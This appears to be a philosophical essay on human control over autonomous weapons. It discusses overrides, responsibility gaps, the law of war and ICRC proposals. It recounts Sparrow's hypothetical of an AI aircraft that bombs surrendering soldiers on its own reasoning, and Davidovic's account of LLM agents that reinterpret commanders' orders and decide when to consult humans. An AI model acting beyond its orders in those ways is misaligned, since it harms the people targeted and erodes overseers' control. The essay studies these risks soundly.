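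Some governments call for some human control over weapons without settling whether a human must judge each strike. France would prohibit weapons wholly outside human control but stay flexible about how much human involvement other weapons need, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. China says that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to meet legal standards, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*.

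Agreement among states is not evidence that a moral claim is true. For centuries, governments agreed that a victor could annex conquered land, and this did not make conquest right. The Geneva report is an especially poor guide to morality, because any government could block wording it disliked and several had weapons programmes to protect. The report also doesn't claim to settle the ethics. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability and reliability.

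Governments with very different interests, including Russia and Türkiye, do accept that humans must have some role in keeping these weapons within the law. They disagree about what that role is and whether it can end when someone activates the weapon. Some of their objections are worth considering whatever the motives behind them. If Singapore is right about how little time air defence allows, philosophers who rely on a human override there have a weaker argument. If states agree on a rule, that can also give commanders a new moral reason to follow it, since each side can then rely on the other's restraint.

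### The Review Conference and the Red Cross

Before the Review Conference in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting treaty negotiations. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to this. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN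 General Assembly, according to a Red Cross statement reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The Red Cross wants a treaty that varies the rules by target. ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting others to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a school occupied by soldiers is one only because of how they are using it. If the soldiers leave, the school becomes a civilian building again, and a weapon launched an hour earlier may not detect the change. In the statement reported by Anews, the ICRC also asks states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

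The ICRC's delegate told the United Nations expert group that humans must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC does not think existing law always requires direct control over the weapon itself. The delegate described the measures in the draft as a minimum that should not be optional. Human Rights Watch lists among them the ability to deactivate the weapon and an assurance that only a human could change its targets.

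Under these proposals, a sentry gun could not select and shoot people by itself, however good its override. The drone near the town could not attack ordinary lorries by itself, even if enemy soldiers were using them, and its use against tanks would be subject to further limits. The ship's gun could fire at missiles, and probably at enemy fighters too, because a fighter is military by nature and the gun targets the aircraft, not the pilot. On fighters, the ICRC would be more permissive than Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule. Even if dignity can't explain why a pilot should have less protection than a soldier on foot, a concern about mistakes can, because a computer can recognise a fighter far more reliably than it can tell whether a man walking towards it means to attack or surrender.

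## What an unused power to override contributes

Suppose an officer at the override switch watches the ship's gun shoot down twelve attacking aircraft and never touches the switch. Everything would have happened the same way without the switch, which suggests that it contributed nothing.

If the officer had enough time and information to use the switch well, she could have judged each aircraft before the gun fired, and a stricter author will say that she should have. If she didn't, she could only have guessed when to press it, so the switch would not have protected anyone. Either way, the override doesn't seem to explain why the gun may kill people whom nobody has judged. This is awkward for Miller, who wants to allow on-the-loop weapons where nobody can judge each target, but only if somebody can override them.

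### Stopping an engagement takes less knowledge than judging each target

Using an override well often takes less knowledge than judging every strike, contrary to the dilemma's assumption. A woman on an escalator who sees a scarf caught in the steps can press the emergency stop without knowing whether every other passenger is standing safely. Similarly, if the officer hears on the radio that the squadron belongs to an ally, or sees the gun swing towards the ship's own helicopter, she knows enough to stop the gun without knowing anything about the individual pilots.

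Miller calls the override "meta control" because the supervisor controls whether the machine or a human controls the weapon. His example is a weapon that "goes haywire". The supervisor can see that the weapon is doing something other than its job, even if she couldn't do that job as well as the weapon does.

An override switch can be valuable even if people rarely use it. Suppose that one in a hundred apparent mass attacks is actually a friendly squadron, and that an attentive officer would discover this in time to stop the gun in four cases out of five. Suppose also that he would never stop the gun when the squadron was hostile. The override cuts the chance of destroying a friendly squadron from 1% to 0.2% per engagement, although officers use it in fewer than one engagement in a hundred. The captain doesn't know beforehand which engagements will need it, so he has good reason to want an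 officer at the switch every time, just as a driver has good reason to wear a seat belt on every journey.

Now suppose that the squadron is hostile, but a damaged allied aircraft is trying to reach the ship in the middle of the attack. The radio reports of an enemy attack are correct, and the gun is working as it should. To save the allied pilot, the officer would have to pick out his aircraft from forty others, and she has no time to make that kind of judgement. She would face the same problem in sparing an enemy pilot who drops his bombs into the sea and turns for home. The override protects people against mistakes that affect the whole engagement but does very little about mistakes that affect one target. Something else, such as an empty sea or a computer that is very good at recognising aircraft, has to make those mistakes rare or tolerable.

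Stopping the gun is also risky, because the ship may sink if the officer stops it wrongly. She must have reason to think the problem is serious enough to justify letting the aircraft through. Before the gun starts firing, she may be able to wait a few seconds for better information, but she can't do this safely when bombers are a mile away. The reply to the dilemma therefore works best for problems that are both serious and obvious, such as a gun turning on a friendly helicopter. If she only has a vague feeling that the attack looks odd, she still faces the dilemma.

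### Whether letting a strike proceed is a decision to kill

A defender of the override might go further and argue that the officer, by leaving the switch alone, decides that each pilot will die, so a human has decided on every strike.

People sometimes make decisions by saying nothing. Suppose the treasurer of a club writes to the members that she will spend £5,000 on a new roof unless somebody objects by Friday. A member who reads the letter and says nothing has agreed to the roof. A member who spends the week unconscious in hospital has not, and neither has one who expects the treasurer to expel him if he objects. If the letter mentions only "some repairs", a silent member may have agreed to repairs, but probably not to this roof. Silence counts as agreement only when a person knows what will happen if she stays silent, has time to object, and can object without facing unreasonable consequences.

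In a slow engagement, an officer who examines each aircraft and leaves the switch alone has decided to let the gun destroy that aircraft. In a mass attack, she knows that the gun is shooting at the squadron and that she could stop it, so she plausibly agrees to the engagement. But she doesn't agree to the death of a particular pilot whose aircraft she never noticed, and if she has fallen asleep, she doesn't agree to the engagement either.

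*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes an American delegation's statement to UN experts that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" over the use of force. If so, an operator who lets a strike proceed without thinking about whether to override it exercises no more judgment.

Even if the officer hasn't decided on each death, she has allowed it. Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, other things being equal. But a supervisor who activated the weapon and then watched it fire can't appeal to this distinction, because she did more than let it kill. Similarly, a man who pushes a child into a pond and watches her drown has killed her, and has also failed to save her when he could have.

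Miller makes a similar point with an example. A villain trains his dogs to kill on command, gives them an innocent man's scent, and sends them after the man. The dogs chase him into a forest, where the villain can no longer call them off, and kill him. The villain is guilty of murder, although the dogs did the killing. He would also be guilty if many people carried the scent and the dogs happened to find one of them. Miller concludes that someone who programs and activates a weapon that nobody can override is likewise fully responsible for the killing.

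If the villain has a whistle that would call the dogs back and leaves it in his pocket, he is still a murderer. He is also responsible for failing to call them back, but that doesn't turn the murder into a death he merely allowed. If an acquaintance holds the whistle and doesn't blow it, the acquaintance lets the man die, which is terrible but arguably not murder. An officer who takes over at the switch after the captain has activated the gun is in some ways like the acquaintance, except that she and the captain are carrying out a plan together.

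### The power to intervene and the guidance of an act

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who could intervene but doesn't need to. In a simplified version of the case, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith, and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that can make him do it. Black would rather not use the device, so he waits to see whether Jones will change his mind. Jones doesn't waver and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never uses the device.

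Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that a person can be responsible for what he did even if he could not have done otherwise. Some philosophers reject this conclusion, but the case also shows, more simply, that Jones guided the shot even though Black had the power to determine whether Smith was shot. The ship's officer has the opposite power, to prevent a shot but not to force one. But while she leaves the switch alone, she guides the gun no more than Black guided Jones.

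In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person has "guidance control" over an act if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. She can have this control even if she could not have done otherwise. A learner driver who steers round a corner, for instance, guides the turn even though her instructor could have stopped it with a second brake pedal.

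Unlike Jones, who can answer for the shot he guided, the gun cannot answer for anything. If a person guided the gun's shot, it was most likely the captain, who set the gun to fire at attacking aircraft. The philosopher Wood (2026) supports this with the example of a thermostat that he sets to 72°F. The thermostat turns the heating on and off without him, but it does so to carry out his setting, so he has guidance control over the temperature. The same idea underlies his view that limits set before deployment can be enough to control a weapon. If he is right, control does not require an override.

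Wood is partly arguing against two other philosophers who start from the same account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions that any autonomous system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
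- Tracing: someone can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. As Wood quotes the condition, that human must have a proper moral understanding.

Neither condition mentions an override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being in the loop is enough for control, because a person in the loop may influence only the less important parts of a process, have too little information, or misunderstand what the machine can do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on how closely the machine's behaviour varies with the person's reasons and goals.

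An unused override can contribute to control partly because tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different. Suppose no ceasefire happens during the battle. If one had happened, the gun by itself would have kept firing, but an attentive officer would have stopped it. So the officer improves the tracking even if she never touches the switch, but only by watching the battle and listening to the radio. The switch adds nothing if nobody is paying attention. And neither the gun nor the officer is likely to respond to a reason that concerns only one pilot among forty.

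Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust well enough to morally relevant changes around them. Wood replies that this is too much to expect of a machine. Suppose a colleague visiting his office has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat can't take this into account. If Wood forgets to change the setting, he fails in his duty to his colleague, but he still controls the thermostat. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using that control recklessly.

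Wood is right that we can control simple devices that track no moral reasons, but his example also shows why somebody might want an override. Wood supposes that he can set the thermostat only in the early morning. If the colleague began to shiver that afternoon, it would be much better if Wood could turn the heating on. The override would let him use information he didn't have that morning, even though he would have control over the temperature without it.

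### Sparrow's argument that nobody may be responsible

The tracing condition is meant to deal with a problem that *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) made famous. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. Its reason may be that guarding prisoners would tie up too many forces, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. If a human had done this, we would try him for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that in this case we can't fairly try anyone.

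The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. We blame commanders when artillery shells land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose their targets. The more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. We cannot punish the machine because it cannot suffer, and Sparrow thinks that something we cannot punish is not morally responsible.

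Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to answer for what they do. If nobody can answer for a death, he argues, we have treated the dead soldier like vermin, and his family cannot find out who killed him and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use these weapons, and that an army that does so is unfair either to the people the weapons kill or to the officer it chooses to blame.

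The argument concerns machines that have something like beliefs and values of their own and revise them as they learn, so it doesn't apply to the ship's gun. Sparrow accepts that weapons with only limited autonomy raise no new problem, and the captain can answer for the gun much as he would for a shell.

Sparrow considers requiring a human to approve every attack by those machines. He thinks this would solve the problem for a while, but that armed forces would abandon it as battles became faster and enemies attacked the radio links. He adds that a human decision may itself depend on a machine. If a computer wrongly marks an aircraft as a foe on a fighter pilot's display, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting it down. Vetoes raise the same difficulty. A supervisor who sees white flags and lets the bombing continue is plainly responsible for it, but she is much less clearly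 responsible if all she sees is a symbol that means "hostile".

Miller's villain is a partial answer to Sparrow. Sparrow can point out that the villain wants his victim dead, whereas the commander never wanted prisoners bombed. But Miller adds in a footnote that the villain would also be responsible if the dogs killed a birdwatcher by mistake, because everyone knows that birdwatchers visit the forest. In his 2025 article, he applies the same idea to learning weapons. If these weapons are unpredictable and might kill many people, he argues, politicians and commanders who knew or should have known this are responsible when they use them and people die unjustly.

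This makes Sparrow's responsibility gap much smaller. A commander who sends an unpredictable machine into battle knows that it is unpredictable, so she can be guilty of recklessness. If it massacres prisoners, though, she isn't guilty of choosing the massacre, and perhaps nobody is. Whether that matters depends on what we owe the victims' families. It may be enough to identify someone who took an unreasonable risk and can explain why, which we can usually do. If we owe them someone who chose the deaths, we can't provide one, but the same is true of many deaths from misdirected shells.

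### Joint responsibility and the silent supervisor

Miller also argues that people can be responsible for a killing together. Roughly, people act jointly if each does their own part, believing that the parts together will achieve an end they all share. Suppose a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from close-up drone video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller says they are jointly responsible for killing the man. On his view, each person can be fully responsible for a joint killing, rather than bearing only a fraction of the responsibility.

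A supervisor can be a party to a killing without ever using her override. Similarly, a lookout who stands outside a house during a burglary, ready to whistle if the police come, is one of the burglars even if they never come and he never whistles. He shares the others' aim, and they went in relying on him. The ship's officer shares the captain's aim of defending the ship, and the captain may have switched the gun to automatic mode partly because she was there to stop it. That makes her a party to the killings even if she made no decision about any particular pilot.

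It doesn't follow that she is to blame if the gun shoots down an ally. Miller distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from being blameworthy for it. If the officer and the captain took all reasonable care and the gun still killed an allied pilot, they would be responsible for his death in the sense that they should report it, explain it and try to prevent another, but nobody should punish them.

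In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman defends a harsher view of commanders. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and also killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were also to blame, because they should have known that he could not tell legitimate targets from innocent people. He thinks that commanders have the same duty to know the limits of a weapon. Sparrow objects that this may be unfair to commanders, but Schieman would hold them responsible even if it is.

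Schieman concedes more than he needs to. Green's superiors had months of warnings and could have taken away his rifle, so it is fair to blame them. Judging people by what they should have known is fair because it depends on what they could have found out. A supervisor with two seconds and a misleading symbol on her screen could not have found out anything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point that involving a human does not guarantee that the human is effective, especially when a system works much faster and on a larger scale than people can.

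Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control may be unfair to them and hard for courts to enforce. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a nominal veto provides none of these. A government that wants to use a weapon may also be tempted to rely on a nominal veto so that it has someone to blame when the weapon goes wrong. Similarly, if a bank makes one clerk sign a thousand loans a day, the signature on a bad loan identifies the clerk without showing that anyone read the application.

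Miller suggests closing gaps in responsibility by designing military roles so that particular people have clear duties. This can work well for the officer at the switch. Her superiors can tell her which signs to look for, authorize her to stop the gun without asking permission, and hold her to account if she ignores a warning she had time to act on. But regulations can't give her more time than the battle allows. If a navy puts her where she cannot do her duty, the people who put her there deserve most of the blame for what follows.

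### Being responsible for a strike and being justified in it

Suppose the officer does have time to stop the gun. She sees that a single approaching aircraft is an airliner and understands that the gun is about to shoot it down, but she lets it fire because she is angry with the country that owns the airliner. The strike is still a massacre, even though she had full control and there is no gap in responsibility, since she is clearly to blame.

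Suppose instead that the switch breaks without anyone noticing, and the gun then destroys a bomber that is about to sink the ship. Destroying the bomber wasn't wrong just because nobody could have stopped the gun, and the captain is still responsible for having chosen to use it. Schieman likewise holds that the people who laid the CAPTOR mine were responsible for its use, because they chose when, where and how to use it.

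An override can therefore help ensure that someone is responsible for a strike, by adding a person who could have prevented it, without making the strike justified. This is a serious problem for the strong reading of Miller's claim, on which nobody has to judge each strike because someone can stop any of them. If the gun kills a pilot and his family asks why, saying that an officer could have stopped it identifies whom to ask but doesn't answer the question. The officer would still have to give a reason that concerns the pilot or his squadron, such as that they were attacking the ship and there was no other way to save the crew. If she never considered him individually, her answer depends on whether the captain's judgement about the squadron also covered him.

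## Whether one judgement can cover many uses of force

One judgement can cover many people if the reason behind it applies to all of them alike. A headteacher can close a school of 600 pupils with one decision because the snow is the same for everyone, but expelling them all would take 600 decisions because each pupil has behaved differently. A captain who sets the gun to fire at an attacking squadron assumes that the attack justifies firing on everyone in the squadron alike. Stricter authors think that killing, like expulsion, always requires a separate judgement about each person.

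### Shots, targets, engagements and missions

The each-use requirement applies to each target, and nobody thinks it applies to each shot. A close-in gun fires dozens of rounds a second, and an officer who judges that it may destroy an aircraft has judged all the rounds this takes. A judgement could also cover a whole engagement, such as the squadron's attack, or a whole mission, such as a week's patrol in which several squadrons might attack.

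The size of the unit matters less than what can change within it. If twelve bombers approach in formation for one minute, the captain may have nothing new to consider after judging the first bomber. A single bomber that circles the ship for an hour may drop its bombs, lose an engine and radio for help, so the officers would have to judge it more than once. A captain who decided on Monday to shoot down whatever attacked that week would be deciding about Thursday's aircraft while knowing almost nothing about them.

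Heyns would object to this approach. In a passage that Heller quotes, he says the decision to use force is so grave that a human must "decide afresh" in each instance. A judge who has sentenced eleven burglars must still hear the twelfth, because his circumstances might be different. But if the twelfth pilot could not differ from the others in any way that mattered, deciding afresh would only repeat the same reasoning. Someone who thinks we owe each pilot a fresh decision will still insist on one, but not because it would lead to better decisions.

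### What the law of war calls an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Firing the ship's gun at a bomber is therefore an attack even though the ship is defending itself. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by the Protocol, according to the ICRC. The United States has signed but not ratified it. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* warns lawyers not to end their inquiry with Article 49. The article also includes no method for counting attacks.

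Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military
- choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as is feasible
- refrain from launching the attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive beside the military advantage.

Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This rule comes close to requiring weapons to have an override, but an army doesn't break it just by firing a shell that nobody can recall. If someone can stop the weapon, they must do so once either problem becomes apparent.

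Most of these duties concern civilians on land. For a battle between a ship and aircraft far out at sea, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and the remaining duties come from other rules of naval and air warfare. The Protocol therefore requires comparatively little in Miller's main example.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether one attack can contain many strikes. In a 2018 post on ethics and autonomous weapons, the ICRC says that these weapons by definition "can self-initiate attacks". This suggests that the gun starts a new attack whenever it fires at a new aircraft, so a captain who activates it once may not have decided on any of the twelve attacks that follow. The ICRC adds that there must be a close connection between what the user intends and the specific attack that results, and that it is not enough for humans to have developed,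 deployed and activated the weapon.

Heller's examples suggest a different way of counting attacks. Soldiers who lay down a barrage are attacking an area, whatever their shells hit, and in the same way the captain launches one attack when he activates the gun. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the whole attack and not of isolated parts, which makes sense only if an attack can have parts.

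Both ways of counting attacks need limits. If every shell in a barrage were a separate attack, gunners would have to verify their target several times a minute. If an attack could last as long as a commander liked, a drone could hunt tanks across a province for a month after a single check. Article 51 of the Protocol sets one limit by forbidding forces to bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. The article has no equivalent rule for targets on the open sea.

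Agreement on how to count attacks would settle who has which legal duties, but not whether the captain's judgement was good enough. He would know just as much about the twelfth pilot whether lawyers called the engagement one attack or twelve. The rule about towns does have a moral point, because treating separate targets there as one endangers the civilians who live between them. The captain's engagement at sea doesn't pose that danger.

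### Miller's argument from moral ramification

Miller argues that war lacks the fixed board, fixed rules and limited set of possible moves that a chess computer can rely on. When the United States declared war on Japan in 1941, it did not know that victory would follow the atomic bombing of two cities. Winning a battle is a step towards a victory that nobody can yet describe in detail, and commanders revise or abandon these steps as the enemy responds.

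The aims at different levels also conflict. A soldier may want to advance to help a comrade under heavy fire when his company needs to retreat. Permissive rules about when to shoot may win more firefights but kill more civilians. Generals may want to crush an opponent when their government wants to limit losses to make a lasting peace possible. Necessity, discrimination and proportionality also depend on each other, so whether a strike is justified can depend on facts about the whole war. Miller calls this "moral ramification".

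Miller concludes that engineers are very unlikely ever to program the three principles into a weapon. They would have to replace moral terms with descriptions that a machine can detect, so a ban on killing the innocent might become a ban on firing at two-legged things without a weapon or a particular uniform. That rule would not protect a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves. The rules would also have to depend on one another and guide people acting together, not just single robots. A sharply defined rule also needs a self-contained situation, and Miller thinks that something outside the situation will always override or qualify the rule. Adding rules about when to break the rules would raise the same problem again.

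### The argument that moral judgement cannot be put into rules

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, describes how a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* repeats Scharre's point that an autonomous weapon might have attacked her, perhaps legally. A programmer could add an exception for children, but the rules would probably get some other case wrong.

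Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that such cases will always turn up. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out their argument:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
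2. Nobody can do this.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, Purves and his co-authors rely partly on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that the best generalisations about how to behave hold "only for the most part". He thought that however subtle our rules are, we will meet cases in which following them mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgement uses general principles at all. Less radical philosophers think we need judgement to apply the principles we have. Purves and his co-authors don't say what judgement requires beyond rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to revise our principles in the light of particular cases, but they think computers can have none of these.

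Danaher doubts the first premise. Programmers can have a machine infer principles from many examples, and might one day copy the workings of a human brain, without anyone writing the principles down. He also warns that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to turn out false. Language models that now interpret orders in plain English lend his doubt some support, because nobody gave them a complete list of rules for doing so. This leaves open whether a machine that gives acceptable answers is exercising judgement.

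Another objection is that a machine without moral judgement might still kill fewer of the wrong people. In Danaher's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the facts, while a machine does so 5% of the time. Over 24 targets, the soldier would make 4.8 mistakes on average and the machine 1.2. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution, and that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. They also argue that people who fight must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot. That argument is about a machine's motives and doesn't show that a human judgement made in advance is made too early.

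A captain who relies on a prior judgement does the judging himself, but he must turn that judgement into a rule for the gun, such as "fire at any aircraft approaching on an attacking course". McDowell's point applies to that rule too.

### How a prior judgement can cover a squadron

Miller's argument about ramification seems to count against his own example. He says that in any self-contained situation, including an air strike or a battle, considerations from outside it will inevitably override or qualify a sharp rule. The squadron's attack on the ship is surely such a situation. Perhaps the enemy government is about to make peace, and losing its last squadron would bring down the ministers who want peace. If judgement depends on facts like this, it is hard to see how the captain can judge a whole squadron in advance.

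Part of the answer is that the captain can take the wider war into account before he gives the gun its rule. Parents can leave a babysitter instructions for one evening, even though they couldn't write a rulebook for bringing up a child. They know their son has a cold and needs to be in bed by eight, and they needn't say what to do when he is fifteen. Much of what matters in the wider war also changes slowly. The fleet will need the ship as much when the last aircraft arrives as when the first did. If the government is close to making peace, the captain is more likely to know this than an officer watching a radar screen.

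Still, a babysitter can ignore her instructions if the house catches fire, but the gun can't, so the captain's rule is safe only if little can go wrong while it is in force. The best reply on Miller's behalf is that much less can go wrong because no civilians are present.

In a town, one vehicle may be on an empty road and the next outside a school. A strike on the second might be disproportionate, and also unnecessary if a slower method of attack would be safer, so someone has to apply all three principles again for each vehicle. Over an empty sea, the principles still depend on one another, but there are few facts that would lead to different judgements about different aircraft.

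Even Sparrow, who thinks autonomous targeting is wrong, says in *Robots and Respect* that the case for it in "specific restricted domains" is stronger than critics usually admit. The ICRC post says armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming projectiles, vehicles and aircraft, and in highly constrained settings. It calls for limits on the weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, area and period of operation. These limits reduce how much can change after a human has judged.

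The reply also weakens Miller's argument from ramification against weapons that nobody can override. If a simple rule is good enough for the gun over an empty sea, that argument doesn't rule out a CAPTOR mine in waters that only enemy submarines use.

### Pilots who turn away, surrender or bail out

Even when no civilians are present, the pilots' situations can change. Some of these changes are easy to provide for. If a pilot turns for home, the law of war generally still allows the ship to shoot him down, but the captain may think this unnecessary and limit the gun to aircraft that are coming closer. This limit will also spare a pilot who is turning to make a second attack, but only until he heads for the ship again. It won't spare a pilot who has dropped all his bombs and is approaching the ship only because his shortest way home passes over it.

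Article 42 of the Protocol forbids attacking anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, though it doesn't protect airborne troops. A captain can obey this rule by setting the gun to ignore small, slow objects. The gun will then also ignore enemy paratroopers, but they are unlikely to land on a warship.

Surrender is harder to provide for. Article 41 forbids attacking someone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, if the attacker recognises this or should in the circumstances. Air forces have no generally accepted signal for surrendering in flight, but a crew could announce it by radio, which the officer would hear but the gun would not detect. If she can only switch the whole gun off, she must choose between killing people who have surrendered and letting the rest of the squadron through.

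Purves and his co-authors acknowledge that accepted methods of war, such as bombing, often give people no chance to surrender, so the gun is not unusual in being unable to accept a surrender. But a bomber crew usually doesn't know that someone below has given up, whereas this officer does. A sailor aiming by hand could choose another aircraft. Engineers could give the officer a similar choice by letting her exempt one aircraft without stopping the gun, which would help if she had time to find it on the screen.

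An allied aircraft among the attackers is a different kind of problem, because the captain was already wrong about that aircraft when he made his judgement. He can set the gun to spare any aircraft that sends a friendly identification signal, but battle damage may have disabled the ally's transmitter. He can reasonably judge that the risk of hitting an ally is low enough to accept, given the danger to the ship, but not that every aircraft the gun destroys will be hostile.

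The *Normative Epistemology* chapter considers a similar case, in which someone fires at a building and a child then walks into it. For most of history, it says, people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, if those who fired did as well as their knowledge and abilities allowed. A weapon that could detect the child and abort its attack would make the death harder to excuse. Similarly, a captain who chose a cheaper gun over one that recognised damaged allies has a weaker excuse than a captain who had no alternative.

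### One shared error or many separate ones

An invented example shows how the choice between one judgement and many affects the risk of a wrongful strike, meaning one that destroys an aircraft that isn't hostile. Suppose that 24 aircraft approach the ship. If an officer judges each aircraft separately, each judgement has an independent 2% chance of error. If the captain instead makes one judgement about the whole group beforehand, there is a 2% chance that it is wrong about all 24.

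| | 24 separate judgements | One prior judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful strikes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Chance of at least one | 38% | 2% |
| Chance of four or more | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of 24 | practically zero | 2% |

The averages are equal because 24 × 0.02 and 0.02 × 24 are both 0.48. The officer has a 98% chance of being right about each aircraft, so her chance of being right about all 24 is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%, which leaves about a 38% chance of at least one wrongful strike. The captain will rarely make a mistake, but if he does, he will destroy an entire friendly squadron.

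A veto is much more useful against the captain's kind of error than against separate errors. If the officer at the switch realises after the fourth strike that the squadron is friendly, she can spare the other twenty aircraft. If she always realised this by then, the average number of wrongful strikes would fall from 0.48 to 0.08, and if she did so four times in five, it would fall to 0.16. With separate errors, she learns nothing about the next twenty aircraft from discovering that the fourth strike was wrongful. Stopping the gun would, on average, prevent 0.4 wrongful strikes but let through 19.6 genuine attackers.

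The comparison assumes that a hurried judgement about a single aircraft is as reliable as a calm judgement about the squadron, and that the gun never misidentifies an aircraft. Both assumptions may be false. If the officer has a 5% chance of error each time, the average rises to 1.2 wrongful strikes. On the other hand, the gun can misidentify individual aircraft even when the captain is right about the squadron, which adds separate errors to any error he makes about the whole group.

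The other assumption is that the officer's errors are independent. The *Normative Epistemology* chapter describes a soldier in a tank whose usually reliable data feed has come under enemy control. The false feed shows civilians in front of a building, and the soldier's belief that they are there is true only by coincidence. If the enemy tampered with the ship's radar feed, an officer who judged 24 aircraft one by one could be wrong about all of them for the same reason. Judging each aircraft separately protects people against such shared errors only if the judgements draw on separate evidence.

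### Weapons that interpret their orders

So far, the captain's rule has stayed the same from the moment he activated the gun. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic considers AI agents built on large language models, which don't keep to a fixed rule. These agents can plan a task, use other systems to carry it out, check the results and try again. She is mainly concerned with agents that combine and sift battlefield data or manage a battle, and she argues that armed forces can't justifiably use these for lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions.

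A commander might tell such an agent to "maintain air superiority" over an area. The agent would divide this order into smaller goals, such as watching for threats and coordinating interceptors, and reorder them when a new aircraft appeared. It might rate a harmless-looking radar pattern as dangerous because a similar one had preceded an ambush. If tree shade had once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, the agent might accept a less certain match the next time, or send another sensor to check. It could also decide when to consult a human. Even if programmers wrote explicit instructions for this, a language model might have to interpret them.

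Davidovic thinks this moves judgement away from humans. As a modest minimum standard, she proposes that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. If the agent has decided what the order means, which evidence matters and how much certainty is enough, the commander's intention may explain very little about why the weapon hit one vehicle and not another.

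She doesn't think that having a human approve the final strike solves the problem. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police didn't tell her about his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's choice of what evidence to give her explains the mistake. Supervising the AI agent as it works may not solve the problem either, because the agent makes too many choices for a person to follow. Supervisors would need another AI tool to interpret the agent's actions, and would then be judging whether the tools were working properly instead of judging the targets.

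One could object that commanders have always relied on staff who interpret orders and choose what to show them. A general who orders a division to hold a valley doesn't decide which bridge to guard, and an intelligence officer may leave out a report that would have changed the general's mind. But staff officers can make moral judgements and answer for them, so humans still make the part of the judgement that the general delegates. If he delegates that part to an AI agent instead, perhaps nobody makes it.

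The argument doesn't apply to all military software, or even to all AI agents. The ship's gun follows a rule the captain can state in a sentence. Davidovic also says there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management system, has an agent of this kind at its centre. But the US Department of Defense announced in January 2026 that it wanted agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Its innovation unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

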